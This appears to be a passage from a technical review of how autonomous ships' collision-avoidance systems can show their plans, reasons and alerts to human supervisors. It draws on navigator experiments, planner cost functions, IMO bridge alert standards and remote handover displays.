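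Van de Merwe and his co-authors organised the resulting list using the four stages of Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, renamed for collision avoidance. According to *Teaming with automation in future maritime systems* (van de Merwe, 2023), condition detection produces a set of detected objects, condition analysis a risk picture, action planning a planned manoeuvre, and action control the manoeuvre itself.

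The stages sort the information but don't determine what to show first. Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues write in *Operationalising Automation Transparency for Maritime Collision Avoidance* that showing everything at once would probably overload the supervisor. They argue that supervisors first want to know whether the system can avoid the collision, so the first layer of their display shows the plan. The second layer adds the analysis behind the plan, and the third adds the data behind the analysis.

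A radar picture of a head-on encounter shows these layers. The first shows own ship's planned track for the next 18 minutes in six-minute steps, with the letters "GW" because the system plans to give way. The second colours the most dangerous target red and another relevant one orange, and labels the type of encounter and vessel. It also has an indicator around own ship showing where it can manoeuvre during the next six minutes. The third circles every detected object in green and lists the sensors' status.

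### The crossing encounter in layers

The table applies this scheme to the crossing encounter, where the plan is a 30-degree turn. Van de Merwe and colleagues have no separate layer for action control because, they argue, the system only executes at that stage and no longer processes information. The last row adds one because a supervisor also has to notice if the rudder doesn't move.

| Layer | What the supervisor sees | What mistake it could reveal |
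|---|---|---|
| Action planning | A track turning to 030°; "GW"; speed steady at 12 knots | A turn to the wrong side, or one that comes too late |
| Condition analysis | The target in red, labelled as a crossing motor vessel; CPA of 0.35 nautical miles on the present course; free headings within 1.2 miles | A fishing vessel that the system treats as an ordinary ship |
| Condition detection | A green circle around each detected object; the state of radar, AIS and cameras | A yacht without a circle; a failed sensor |
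| Action control | Ordered heading 030°, actual heading, rudder angle | A turn that the system has ordered but the ship isn't making |

The first layer needs to show the expected passing distance next to the track, because a track and a label are not quite enough to judge the plan. In the head-on illustration, the system is about to turn 12 degrees to starboard. The same turn at the start of the crossing encounter would also be labelled "GW" and go the correct way, but it would bring the ships within 0.13 nautical miles (about 240 metres) of each other, compared with 650 metres if the ship held its course.

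Starting with the plan also has a weakness. If the system hasn't detected the yacht on 030°, the planned track runs straight towards it but looks sound, and the analysis layer shows no problem because it uses the same list of objects. Only the detection layer, which van de Merwe and colleagues add last, shows that the yacht has no circle. Their order suits a supervisor checking whether the system has a good plan for the traffic it has detected. To find traffic it has missed, the supervisor has to start with the camera or the window and compare that view with the circles.

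### Thirty-four navigators

To test the layers, a navy-certified navigator built 70 situations in a desktop simulator, covering crossing, head-on and overtaking encounters, some near land or among many other ships. In complex situations, an obstacle ruled out some of own ship's manoeuvres, such as a buoy where it would otherwise turn. Two independent navigators checked the situations for realism over a day and a half. In a second workshop, two navigators talked through five situations with the layers drawn in, describing how they thought the system would solve the conflict rather than how they would solve it themselves.

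In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload* (2024), Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues asked 34 navigators to interpret what a collision and grounding avoidance system was showing them. The experiment used 16 traffic situations at two levels of complexity. Four levels of transparency varied how much the navigators saw of the system's decisions, planned actions, reasoning and inputs.

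Navigators had better situation awareness when the display showed more information, and their mental workload did not rise. However, they took longer to understand the system's decisions and planned actions when the display also showed the system's reasoning. Complex traffic reduced awareness, raised workload and lengthened comprehension time at every level of transparency, except that the added information cancelled out the effect of complexity on Level 2 awareness (understanding).

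The exception is the most useful result for designers, since supervisors most need help in complex traffic. Part of the gain may follow almost automatically from the test design, though, because a navigator asked which ship gives way can score well by reading "GW" on the screen and remembering it. The result shows that the layers convey the system's reasoning to experienced navigators. Finding out whether those navigators would notice that the reasoning was wrong takes experiments on intervention.

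Twenty more seconds of reading before approving the 30-degree turn reduced the passing distance by about 45 metres, which matters little on the open sea at 4.6 miles but a lot when the supervisor arrives late, or in a narrow channel. Van de Merwe and colleagues advise care in time-critical applications. The unchanged workload may also depend on having enough time, because people who can read at their own pace can take longer instead of working harder.

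### Layers in a simulator

A second experiment was less encouraging. Madsen, Brandsæter and colleagues (2025), in *Improving decision transparency in autonomous maritime collision avoidance*, designed layers of labels, diagrams and simulations and tested them on nautical students and licensed navigators in a simulator. They measured awareness with SAGAT and asked participants how satisfied they were. Participants preferred layers that support Level 3 awareness (foresight). But the layers did not improve awareness at every level, and participants tended towards passive decision-making.

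The tasks probably explain more of the difference between the two studies than rival definitions of transparency, which are an unlikely cause because van de Merwe co-authored both. In the 2024 experiment, navigators had to interpret the system, so reading the layers was their whole task. In a bridge simulator, people normally have to follow moving traffic, and looking at a diagram takes time away from watching the ships. Passivity could also hardly have shown up in the 2024 experiment, because navigators who only had to interpret a plan had no decisions to make.

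The two studies also varied different things. Van de Merwe's design treats the planned track as the minimum and adds reasons and data to it, so it tested how more information affects someone who can already see what comes next. Madsen and colleagues compared layers that showed different aspects of the operation, so participants could like or dislike the forecast itself. A preference for forecasts fits van de Merwe's choice to put the plan first.

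Experience may also affect how people use the label. A licensed navigator who sees a red target on the starboard bow already knows the rule and can use the label as a check, while a student may need the label to find the rule and is then more likely to accept it without question. Averages over a mixed group can hide this difference, so a follow-up study should report the two groups separately and show both the same layers in still and moving traffic.

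People's preference for a layer is weak evidence that it works. A forecast saves them the hardest mental work, so they may well prefer it for the same reason that it makes them passive. Similarly, Zhang and colleagues found in their review that explanations improve people's understanding more consistently than their trust, and that most guidelines on increasing trust through transparency come from subjective experience and have had little testing.

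### What other industries found

Most experiments on transparency have been done in fields other than shipping. The 2022 review by van de Merwe and colleagues covers 17 of them, nine from the military and the rest from aviation, cars, civil defence, robotics and nuclear power. The results depend on the participant's task.

| The person's task | Studies | Situation awareness | Workload | Performance |
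|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer the system's proposals | 6 | Too few measurements to judge | Unchanged | Mostly more correct answers; response times went both ways |
| Supervise and step in | 5 | Unchanged or better | Mostly lower | Mostly better |
| Monitor only | 6 | Mixed | Mixed | Hardly measured |

On a ship, the first task corresponds to approving an action before it is taken, and the second to supervising with the power to veto or take over. The results in both rows favour transparency. When people responded to proposals, three of the studies found that transparency helped them accept good ones and reject bad ones, and none found that it made their decisions less accurate. The case for transparency is weakest when people only watch, as a supervisor does for most of an uneventful voyage.

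Twelve of the 17 studies tested students or other laypeople rather than people who do these jobs, and sample sizes ranged from 10 to 176. The studies also measured awareness in different ways. One used both SAGAT and SART, a questionnaire in which people rate their own awareness. It found a benefit only with SAGAT, possibly because SART measures how confident people feel. Differences in method could therefore explain some of the disagreement between studies, including disagreement about ships.

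The best comparison with professional crews comes from nuclear power. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports three experiments with licensed operators in a full plant simulator. In the first two, automation controlled individual parts of the plant, such as controllers and protective shutdowns, and the transparent displays showed automatic activity next to the component concerned. Operators responded faster to faults, noticed more deviations and found the work less complex. Their awareness improved only in the second experiment, and only when spoken feedback included why equipment had failed as well as what had failed.

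In the third experiment, an automated system ran whole procedures, including a cold start-up of the plant, and two extra displays showed what it was doing. This time awareness and workload did not change, but operators noticed fewer deviations and checked less. According to the review, this happened because they had to monitor the plant and the automation at once, and because the separate displays drew their attention away from the plant.

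An autonomous navigation system resembles the third case more than the first two because it takes over a whole task that used to belong to the officer, so the third result is a serious warning. But that experiment changed both what the automation did and where operators had to look to follow it. If the separate displays caused the problem, van de Merwe's layers should avoid it, because most of them sit on the radar picture itself. If the cause was having to follow an independent system in addition to the process, drawing the layers on the radar won't solve it. Telling these causes apart would take a further experiment that shows the same automated procedures on the operators' ordinary displays.

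Transparency can also include telling operators before the watch how the automation makes its decisions. In *Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025), 72 psychology students played a simplified ship-collision game with an automated adviser that was right in seven of eight turn recommendations. The experimenters told the students in advance that the adviser weighed safety, efficiency and the collision rules. When its advice was correct, students followed 72% of its turn recommendations, compared with 66% in an earlier version that ignored the rules. The increase came from left turns, which go against the usual rule, where compliance rose from 48% to 61%. Both the adviser and the instructions had changed, so the increase can't be attributed to the explanation alone.

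In a second experiment, half of 56 students also saw how confident the adviser was in each recommendation. They followed its recommended turns 75% of the time, compared with 72% for the other half, a difference that could easily be chance. The confidence figures may have been too poorly matched to the adviser's accuracy to help. On easy encounters it was always right but showed a confidence of 75 to 80%. On difficult ones it was wrong about two times in five and still showed 65 to 69%. A drop of about ten points in confidence gives a supervisor little warning of a forty-point drop in accuracy. Before a shipboard system displays percentages next to its targets, they would need to be checked against the system's own record.

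### Passive supervisors

Mariners already worry about passivity. *Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations* (Jirak et al., 2026) reports a survey of 66 maritime professionals and students, about half of them captains or officers of the watch. One respondent feared that the officer "would stop thinking by himself", and others feared that junior officers would no longer learn to judge traffic.

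The respondents did not describe themselves this way. They looked at pictures of two encounters, wrote down what they would do, and then saw an assistant's decision with a score for how much speed and rudder had influenced it. They typically disagreed that seeing the assistant had changed their intentions. This is weak evidence about passivity, because the assistant always gave the correct answer and most respondents had already reached it themselves, so they had nothing to change. They had also formed their own view first, which a supervisor whose screen opens with a planned track never has to do.

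The order could matter a good deal. An officer who works out the crossing encounter unaided has to find the target, estimate the CPA, recall Rule 15 and choose a turn. A supervisor who starts from the track and the label "GW" only has to check them for errors, and people may stop sooner when checking an answer than when working one out. This would explain the tendency that Madsen and colleagues saw, but it is a hypothesis that their study was not designed to test.

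A passive supervisor can still make the right decision. If the system proposes a good turn, someone who has checked nothing will press "approve", just as a careful supervisor would. Pharmer and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Sargent and others in which transparency made people more accurate but also more dependent on the automation. Both effects can occur together as long as the automation is usually right. To tell careful supervisors from passive ones, an experimenter must include some bad plans or ask what each person looked at before approving.

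A designer could hide the plan for a few seconds and ask the supervisor to mark the most dangerous ship first. At 4.6 miles, a 15-second pause would reduce the passing distance by 34 metres, which seems acceptable, and the exercise would keep the supervisor in practice. In a late or crowded encounter, the display would have to skip this step. No maritime experiment has yet compared showing the plan before and after the supervisor's judgement, so we can only guess that supervisors would keep judging for themselves after months of seeing correct plans.

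### Time and means to act

Transparency has little effect if the supervisor has no means of control, which Van de Merwe, citing Endsley, lists among its limits. Suppose the screen shows that the 12-degree turn in the crossing encounter would bring the ships within 240 metres of each other. With only "approve" and "reject" buttons, the supervisor can choose only between that turn and the present course, which would keep the ships 650 metres apart. The supervisor needs a way to order a 30-degree turn instead. Madsen and Kim (2024), in *A state-of-the-art review of AI decision transparency for autonomous shipping*, therefore include making alternative decisions easy to carry out as part of the problem.

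Time is the harder limit. Zhang and colleagues describe a plan for one operator to watch six ships in quiet waters, giving each about ten minutes an hour. In the crossing encounter, a 30-degree turn keeps the ships half a mile apart only if it begins within the first 4.8 minutes. If the encounter starts at a random moment in the hour, the chance that the operator is looking at this ship at any point in that window is

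(10 + 4.8) / 60 ≈ 25%

In three cases out of four, the operator would see none of the layers until the moderate turn was no longer enough. The remaining 25% overstates how often the operator would have time to use them, because it includes cases where the operator turns their attention to this ship with one second left.

Transparency can recover some of that time if the display shows plans early. Ten minutes before the encounter begins, the target is 7.4 miles away. If the system already tracks the target at that range and shows its own planned turn, the useful window grows to 14.8 minutes and the chance rises to about 41%. *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?* (Jose, Madsen and colleagues, 2026) describes a display built on this principle. It simulates the traffic in advance and shows the supervisor the coming manoeuvre, compared with alternatives, before the system has to begin it. Forecasts that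 look further ahead are less certain because the target may turn in the meantime, and a supervisor who approves a plan early has to look again if it changes.

The time limit also affects which layers belong on the screen. Zhang and colleagues propose a framework for adjusting the amount and timing of explanation to the risk and the operator's workload, but it still needs testing. A simpler rule would depend on the time left. With ten minutes left, a supervisor can go through all the layers and compare the green circles with the camera. With two minutes, the display should show the planned track, the passing distance and the control that changes them, and leave the reasoning one click away. Removing the detection layer at that point is risky, because a late turn is usually large and may point the ship at water nobody has checked. An object close to the new heading should therefore stay visible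 however little time remains, as should any failed sensor.

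## Explaining why a manoeuvre was chosen

A planned track shows where the ship will go, but a supervisor can still misunderstand the reason for it. Madsen, Brandsæter and Aarset (2023), in *Decision Transparency for Enhanced Human-Machine Collaboration for Autonomous Ships*, told seven senior deck officer students that they were overseeing eight ships from a remote centre. When a ship needed them, the students had at least 60 seconds before it had to manoeuvre. The software showed them only a suggested route. In one scenario, two ships approached from starboard and the route included a turn to port. The students thought the route would take their ship ahead of both, but it passed behind the first and then turned to port to leave more room for the second.

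Afterwards, four students asked to see which collision rules the software had applied. Another suggestion was an animation, available on request, showing the proposed manoeuvre in one window and what would happen if nobody acted in another.

The second window fits the way people usually ask for reasons. Miller (2018), in *Contrastive Explanation*, draws on philosophy and social science for the point that explanations are contrastive, meaning that people want to know why one thing happened instead of another. Researchers call what happened the fact and the alternative the foil. In the crossing encounter, "why turn to starboard?" could mean "instead of holding course?" or "instead of turning to port?", and the two need different answers. Naming the foil also keeps the answer short. Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, found that contrastive questions significantly reduced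 the length of explanations produced by one kind of software agent.

### How the planner chooses

Jose and colleagues build their explanations on an existing planner. Johansen, Perez and Cristofaro, in *Ship Collision Avoidance and COLREGS Compliance using Simulation-Based Control Behavior Selection*, describe how it works. The planner tries out a fixed list of commands in a fast simulation of the ship. The shortest list they recommend has 13 changes of course, from 90 degrees to port to 90 degrees to starboard in steps of 15, and four engine settings: normal, slow, stop and full reverse. That makes 52 combinations. For each one, the planner predicts how own ship and the surrounding traffic will move, then adds up several costs:

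*F*(*m*) = *f*₁(*m*) + *f*₂(*m*) + … + *f*ₙ(*m*)

Here *m* is a candidate manoeuvre and each *f* is one cost. The planner sends the autopilot the candidate with the lowest total cost, then repeats this with new sensor data, for example every five seconds.

Jose and colleagues choose between manoeuvres using seven penalties, which cover collision risk, breaches of the COLREGs, departures from the planned course and speed, and changes from the last command. The penalties for changing the last command stop the ship from switching back and forth between nearly equal plans, which would confuse other navigators.

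In Johansen and colleagues' version, collision risk rises with the square of the ships' relative speed and falls as the time until the danger increases. It also depends on the predicted distance *d* and a chosen safe distance *d*<sub>safe</sub>, typically through the factor

(*d*<sub>safe</sub>/*d*)⁴

The risk cost is zero beyond the safe distance. If both distances are within that limit, passing the target at 0.35 nautical miles instead of 0.85 makes this factor more than 30 times larger.

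The penalty for breaking a rule is harder to set because the COLREGs give no figure for a safe distance, so designers must choose one. Some of the systems that Zhang and colleagues review use fuzzy logic, which grades how well a term applies on a scale from 0 to 1 and can produce advice such as "slightly adjust" or "strongly avoid". With either method, a rule shown on the display as the reason for a manoeuvre reflects the designers' interpretation of that rule.

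### From costs to a sentence

The program compares the chosen manoeuvre with two alternatives. The first is keeping the original course and speed. The second is a type of manoeuvre that a navigator might consider, such as a port turn, a lower speed or a path closer to the original route. The planner has already scored every candidate, so the program can use the best-scoring port turn, for example, which is a fairer comparison than using an obviously bad port turn.

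If *m*\* is the chosen manoeuvre and *a* the foil, the gain on cost *i* is

*G*ᵢ = *f*ᵢ(*a*) − *f*ᵢ(*m*\*)

The program bases its explanation on the cost with the largest gain. At least one gain is positive unless the two totals are equal, because the chosen manoeuvre has the lowest total.

A navigator cannot interpret a gain of 18 units, so the program instead shows the closest point of approach (CPA) for collision risk, the rule number for compliance, and the change of course or speed for deviation. It then inserts these values into a ready-made sentence.

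The following costs for the crossing encounter are invented, with both turns set at 30 degrees:

| Manoeuvre | Risk | Rules | Deviation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn to starboard | 2 | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| Original course | 20 | 5 | 0 | 25 |
| Turn to port | 4 | 10 | 3 | 17 |

The planner chooses the starboard turn. Compared with the original course, the turn scores 18 better on risk and 5 better on rules, but 3 worse on deviation. Risk is the largest gain, so the display would show: "Passes the other ship at 0.85 nautical miles instead of 0.35." Compared with the port turn, it scores 2 better on risk, 10 better on rules and the same on deviation, so the display would cite the rule: "Follows Rule 15. A port turn would cross ahead of the other ship."

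To show the explanation before the ship turns, the program moves the simulated traffic forward five seconds and runs the planner again. It repeats this until the planner changes course or speed, or the prediction becomes too unreliable. Looking ten minutes ahead takes 120 runs, or 6,240 simulated manoeuvres if each run tests the list of 52.

### Where the sentence can mislead

The port turn shows why the translation needs care. If the target held its course, a 30-degree port turn would pass it at 1.5 nautical miles, compared with 0.85 miles for the starboard turn. But if the target's officer turned 30 degrees to starboard at the same moment, the ships would pass only 0.35 miles apart. If own ship turned to starboard instead, the same move by the target would widen the gap to two miles. Johansen and colleagues suggest including such possible turns in the planner's predictions, which would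 justify a higher risk cost for the port turn.

Suppose the company makes risk six times as important. The risk costs become 12 for the starboard turn, 120 for the original course and 24 for the port turn. The planner still chooses starboard, but that turn's largest advantage over the port turn is now 12 on risk instead of 10 on rules. A display that calculates the CPA by assuming that the target holds its course would then show "Passes at 0.85 nautical miles instead of 1.5" as the reason for turning to starboard, which makes the lower-risk turn look riskier. The display therefore has to show the CPA from the same prediction that produced the risk cost.

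The names of the costs can also mislead. Johansen and colleagues put part of the COLREGs' preference for starboard turns into the deviation cost, which is higher for a port turn than for an equal turn to starboard. Their rules cost counts a target as crossing only if the two courses differ by more than 68.5 degrees. After a 30-degree port turn, own ship would head 330° and the target 270°, a difference of 60 degrees, so the rules cost of the port turn would be zero. If the planner still preferred starboard because of the deviation cost, the display would compare 30 degrees to starboard with 30 degrees to port without mentioning any rule.

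Another weakness is that the program shows only what the chosen manoeuvre does better. A supervisor deciding whether to accept it also needs to know the alternative's largest advantage, such as staying on the planned route, especially when the totals are close. A second line could show this. Neither line would show a yacht that the sensors had missed.

### Four officers and sixteen decisions

Jose and colleagues tested the display on four experienced mariners who held, or had held, management-level deck officer certificates. Each watched four videos of traffic on a ferry route. The screen showed the proposed manoeuvre, two alternatives and the explanations, and the mariner accepted or declined the proposal. Own ship was a fast eight-metre boat. The planner had the other vessels' exact positions, there was no shallow water, and the other vessels never turned.

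| Trial | Traffic | Accepted | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | One other ship, head-on in one trial and crossing in the other | 8 | 0 |
| 3 | Two ships head-on | 1 | 3 |
| 4 | Two ships crossing; own ship had to give way to one and hold its course for the other | 3 | 1 |

In the third trial, three of the four officers declined the planner's proposal. They wanted to talk to the other ships and choose a manoeuvre that broke a collision rule. They may well have understood the planner's reasons and still disagreed, because the planner couldn't arrange anything with the other ships. The fourth officer accepted the proposal and found the comparison with the alternative helpful in that trial.

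The officers also answered six questions on a scale from 0 to 10, with 5 as neutral. They rated the explanations favourably overall, as well as for supervising the system and understanding its reasoning. They also liked having an alternative to compare. They were less sure that the explanations contained enough information to decide on a proposal. This may be partly because the display had no camera picture and lacked details that navigators expect from ECDIS or radar plotting.

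The officers rated how the explanations affected their ability to react quickly, and Jose and colleagues interpret these ratings as a sign of added workload. The study did not measure workload or reaction time directly, and participants could pause and rewind the videos. The extra reading could matter more on a real bridge, where the traffic keeps moving.

Jose and colleagues caution that the favourable ratings may partly reflect the novelty of the display, an effect that usually fades. Every officer also saw explanations in every trial, so there was no comparison group. The study gives good reason to develop the method further, but it can't show that explanations improved the officers' decisions.

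### When to explain

The officers disagreed about when explanations should appear. One ignored them in the first trial because the track was clear enough. Another thought they could shorten reaction times in complex traffic with several ships. Jose and colleagues conclude that showing explanations on request may work better than showing them every time.

Showing explanations only on request keeps the screen clear, but a supervisor who has confidently misread the plan has no reason to ask for one. The display could also show an explanation unprompted when the planner's choice is close. In the invented case, the starboard turn has a penalty of 5 and the best port turn 17, so the display could omit the explanation. If the port turn's penalty were 6, a small error in the sensors or the weights could reverse the choice, and the supervisor should see both options. Nobody has yet tested this rule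 on navigators.

One officer expected comparisons to be most useful on large vessels that respond slowly, because the choice of manoeuvre has greater consequences on those ships. A small, agile boat may therefore have been a poor test of the method's value.

Three of the four officers wanted to choose the alternative themselves. One thought a lower speed was seldom worth showing, since navigators rarely slow down to avoid a collision. Choosing the alternative also makes the supervisor think of another manoeuvre, which might counter the passivity that researchers have observed with transparency layers. But choosing takes time, so the program could offer one alternative at first and let the supervisor replace it.

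### Asking the ship in words

A supervisor could also ask the system, "Why not slow down?" In *Keep Me in the Loop*, Robb, Chiyah Garcia and colleagues (2018) combined a conversational interface with a graphical one to improve operators' awareness of remote autonomous vehicles. *Exploring interaction with remote autonomous systems* reports a study in which twelve marine scientists and engineers used a prototype. The study aimed to find out what such an assistant should tell its users and in what style.

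The officers in the third trial had a different need, which was to talk to the other ships. Hodne, Skåden and colleagues, in *Conversational user interfaces for maritime autonomous surface ships*, used a ship simulator to test a prototype that let people on other ships ask an autonomous vessel about its status and intentions in ordinary language. Its answers were coherent, but participants found it less trustworthy than a human officer. It was not connected to the navigation system, so some of its answers were wrong. Its speech also lacked natural intonation, and it seemed unable to collaborate.

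Connecting the language model to the planner would address the wrong answers, because the planner would supply the reason and the model would only put it into words. The model could turn "Why not slow down?" into an alternative manoeuvre, have the planner calculate the costs and then describe the result. If the supervisor asked about a course of 020°, which isn't on the list of 15-degree steps, the planner would have to simulate it first. Negotiating with another ship is harder, because the planner's predictions would also have to include whatever the two ships had agreed.

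### Systems without readable costs

Some navigation software is designed so that people can read its reasoning. El-Mihoub, Tholen and colleagues propose encoding the COLREGs in logic programming, so that the software can show which rules led to its advice. A neural network that has learned to avoid collisions by trial and error contains no explicit list of rules or penalties to show.

Yoshioka and Hashimoto (2024), in *Explainable AI for Ship Collision Avoidance*, built part of the list into the training. Their system uses one network to steer and another to estimate *Q*, the total future reward after a given rudder order. They split the second network so that it produces separate values for reaching the next waypoint and for avoiding each other ship. The gain on each task is then

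*p* = *Q*(chosen rudder angle) − *Q*(rudder amidships)

This is similar to Jose and colleagues' comparison with the original course. Ten minutes into one simulated encounter, own ship turned right and the collision-avoidance value rose. Two and a half minutes later, it turned left, the waypoint value rose and the collision-avoidance value fell, which suggests it was returning to its route despite some added risk.

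*Q* estimates what happens if the rudder stays amidships for one five-second step and the network then steers normally, not what would happen if the ship held its course throughout. The training also discounted future rewards by 2% per step, so a penalty 16 minutes away, as at the start of the crossing encounter, would count for only about 2% of its full size. The comparison might therefore give the supervisor no clear reason for an early turn.

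Yoshioka and Hashimoto warn that the largest gain may not reflect the system's intention. They tried a second measure, which multiplies the danger from each ship by the weight the steering network gives it. The two measures followed a similar trend around 600 seconds but differed between 200 and 500 seconds. Seafarers have not yet judged which is more useful.

Another approach is to train a simpler model to imitate the neural network. In *Approximating a deep reinforcement learning docking agent using linear model trees*, a network docks a simulated vessel while a readable decision tree runs alongside and shows in real time which inputs matter most. However, these explanations describe the tree's own output, so they are reliable only where the tree would have steered the same way as the network.

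A language model can both choose the manoeuvre and explain it. *CORALL* (Agyei, Sarhadi and Naeem) used the small model GPT-4.1 Nano to produce a rule, an action and an explanation, in that order. The system avoided collisions in all 22 standard test encounters and took an average of 0.64 seconds per decision in a hardware test. But in one published example, the model called for immediate action although the time to closest point of approach (TCPA) it had received was −9.24 seconds, which normally means the ships have already passed that point. A stronger model would probably avoid that mistake, but its explanation could still be a plausible story made up after the choice, since the model writes the action before the explanation.

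For learned systems, it may be more practical to explain a manoeuvre's consequences than the reasons for it. A separate simulator could run the network's proposed turn and the supervisor's alternative, compare their passing distances and check both against the rules. The supervisor would learn, for example, that the ship would pass the target at 0.85 miles if it turned to starboard and at 0.35 miles if it kept its original course, but not why the network proposed the turn.

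## Alerts and bringing the supervisor up to date

Planned tracks and explanations only help a supervisor who is looking at them. If the supervisor is busy with another ship or their attention has drifted, the system has to alert them and bring them up to date before the ship needs to turn.

### Four priorities

Ships' bridges already have rules for alerts, because the radar, chart display, steering gear and engines can all raise alerts at once. IMO's *Adoption of Performance Standards for Bridge Alert Management* (2010) sets out how equipment should rank its alerts into four priorities and collect them on one central display.

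| Priority | Meaning | What the officer sees and hears |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency alarm | Immediate danger to life, or to the ship and its machinery; someone must act at once | A separate IMO code covers this |
| Alarm | Needs immediate attention and action | A sound and a flashing message until someone acknowledges it |
| Warning | Not dangerous yet but may become so; needs attention but no immediate action | A brief sound and a flashing message |
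| Caution | Out of the ordinary and worth knowing | A steady message that needs no acknowledgement |

An officer can silence an alarm, but it normally sounds again after 30 seconds if nobody acknowledges it. An unacknowledged warning sounds again or becomes an alarm within five minutes. Officers have to acknowledge alarms and warnings one at a time.

Each alert also has a category, which depends on where a person can deal with it. Danger of collision is in category A because the officer needs the radar or chart to judge it, so the sound comes only from that station. The officer can judge category B alerts from the central display alone. Nobody can acknowledge category C alerts from the bridge. These include some engine alerts, which the engineers deal with.

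### When the software needs an answer

Suppose the software in the crossing encounter can't identify the target's vessel type and requests help 12 minutes before the CPA. "Warning" is the best category for this alert, since nothing is dangerous yet, but the IMO has defined the term in two ways. The 2010 standard defines a warning as a condition that needs immediate attention but no immediate action. IMO's *Code on Alerts and Indicators, 2009* (2009) defines it as a condition that needs neither, so a supervisor who learned that definition might finish another job before responding.

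A request for help also has a deadline, which the four priorities don't show. An unanswered warning may take five minutes to sound again, which is too long when the request concerns a 30-degree turn. If every request were an alarm, a question the supervisor has eight minutes to answer would sound the same as a rudder failure. A visible countdown would distinguish the two better than another priority level.

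On a bridge, acknowledging an alert means that an officer has noticed it. Navigation software could wrongly treat the acknowledgement as a sign that someone is solving the problem, and wait. The supervisor therefore needs one button to acknowledge the alert and another to enter a decision, and only the second should stop the countdown.

Two more of the standard's rules work less well ashore. The first is that when the central display loses contact with a piece of equipment, it shows a warning and removes that equipment's alerts from the active list. This is acceptable on a crewed bridge, where people can still hear the equipment's own alerts, but nobody hears them on an empty ship. A shore display should keep the last known alerts and mark them as old. The second is Category C, which relies on engineers elsewhere on the ship, and an empty ship has none.

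Riviera's *Engineroom alarms need dedicated standards* reports that in early 2026 the IMO was considering whether to add engine-room alarms to the bridge standard. IMarEST, the marine engineers' institute, asked for a separate standard because bridge and engineering teams have different needs. A lone supervisor ashore could still receive both kinds of alert.

### Twelve, six or two minutes

The table shows what a supervisor could still achieve in the crossing encounter if alerted at each of three times. As before, the ship turns instantly and the company wants a passing distance of half a mile.

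| Alert before CPA | Range (nautical miles) | CPA after an immediate 30° turn to starboard | CPA after an immediate 90° turn to starboard | Time left to order the 90° turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 minutes | 3.4 | 0.54 | 2.15 | 8 minutes 15 seconds |
| 6 minutes | 1.7 | 0.10 | 0.95 | 2 minutes 15 seconds |
| 2 minutes | 0.7 | 0.19 | 0.15 | None |

With 12 minutes' notice, the supervisor has about half a minute to order the moderate turn and more than eight minutes to order the sharp one. With six minutes' notice, only the sharp turn works. With two minutes' notice, either turn brings the ships closer than the 0.35 miles at which they would pass if own ship held its course. A supervisor who has just sat down and sees a ship to starboard will probably turn to starboard, which is normally right but here makes things worse.

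Earlier alerts rest on less certain forecasts. If the ships' relative speed is *v*, the time to the CPA is *τ* and the forecast direction of relative motion is wrong by a small angle *δ* in radians, the error in the CPA is about

*vτδ*

A typical error of three degrees shifts the forecast passing distance by 0.18 nautical miles at 12 minutes, 0.09 at six and 0.03 at two. Suppose a ship will pass at a safe 0.7 miles, and the system alerts whenever the forecast falls below 0.5. If the errors follow a bell curve, a check at 12 minutes gives a false alert about one time in eight. A check at six minutes gives one about one time in eighty, and a check at two minutes practically never does.

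Other ships' intentions add more uncertainty than the sensors do. If the target came from port, it would have to give way, and most such ships turn in good time. If 19 out of 20 do so between 12 and 6 minutes before the CPA, 19 out of 20 alerts at 12 minutes would be unnecessary. In the original encounter, own ship has to give way, so the system gains little by waiting to see what the target does and can alert the supervisor earlier than it would if the target had to give way.

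When to alert the supervisor also depends on what the supervisor is doing. Porathe (2023), in *Alarm and hand-over concepts for human remote operators of autonomous ships*, asks whether an operator needs "six seconds or six minutes" to get into the loop. An officer who has followed the encounter from the bridge may need only seconds, while an operator who has been working on another ship is more likely to need minutes. Porathe proposes "operator readiness levels", set by the shift schedule, which the software would use to estimate how quickly the operator will respond. It could then alert a busy operator at 12 minutes and an attentive one at eight. The full time budget for a takeover must also cover steps other than understanding the alert.

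### A display for someone who has just sat down

Thomas Porathe, a design researcher at NTNU who worked on MUNIN's shore control centre, has sketched a "quickly getting into the loop display" that opens when an alert sounds. In *Human-Automation Interaction for Autonomous Ships*, he writes that it should show the tactical situation at a glance, show the software's interpretation of it and planned actions, and offer simple ways to intervene. The display is meant for decisions one to ten minutes ahead, and the software handles anything faster.

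*Remote Monitoring of Autonomous Ships* (Porathe, 2022) describes a screen with an icon at the top left that shows what is wrong. For a close encounter, the icon depicts the other ship's type and size, from the angle an officer on board would see it. Other icons stand for a mechanical failure or a navigational hazard. A countdown shows how long remains until the software acts. A weather symbol shows wind, current and visibility. Visibility matters because different collision rules apply in fog.

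Below these, there is a short text on the problem, the relevant rule, and what the software will do and when, with a chart or camera picture. The border is yellow for information, orange for a warning and red for an alarm, which makes three levels, compared with four on the bridge.

For the crossing encounter, the screen might show a cargo ship seen from its port side, clear visibility, and the text "Crossing from starboard. Rule 15: give way. Turning to 030° in 3:00." A supervisor could read that in a few seconds. Each item always appears in the same place, so operators can practise finding it.

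Porathe acknowledges the main weakness. If the software hasn't detected a problem, the screen never opens, and if it has misdiagnosed the problem, the screen shows the wrong information and delays the supervisor. Showing a fishing vessel with a cargo ship icon would be especially misleading, because the supervisor sees the icon first.

The SEAMLESS design that Krogness describes gives operators the full overview after an alert, whereas Porathe's design gives them a reduced picture. A full overview takes longer to read but gives the supervisor a better chance of catching a wrong diagnosis. Nobody appears to have compared the two approaches.

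All three of Porathe's papers are proposals. Pandemic restrictions ruled out interviews and focus groups for the first, and the later two report no user tests either.

### What happened in the meantime

Porathe's screen shows the present and the near future but doesn't summarize the past, which can matter just as much. He gives the example of the cruise ship Viking Sky, which lost all power in a storm off Norway in March 2019 with 1,373 people aboard. Between five and nine on the morning of the blackout, the engines set off 18 alarms for low lubricating oil. The crew acknowledged each alarm, and each cleared within seconds. In the early afternoon the engines shut down automatically, and the ship drifted to within about a ship's length of grounding.

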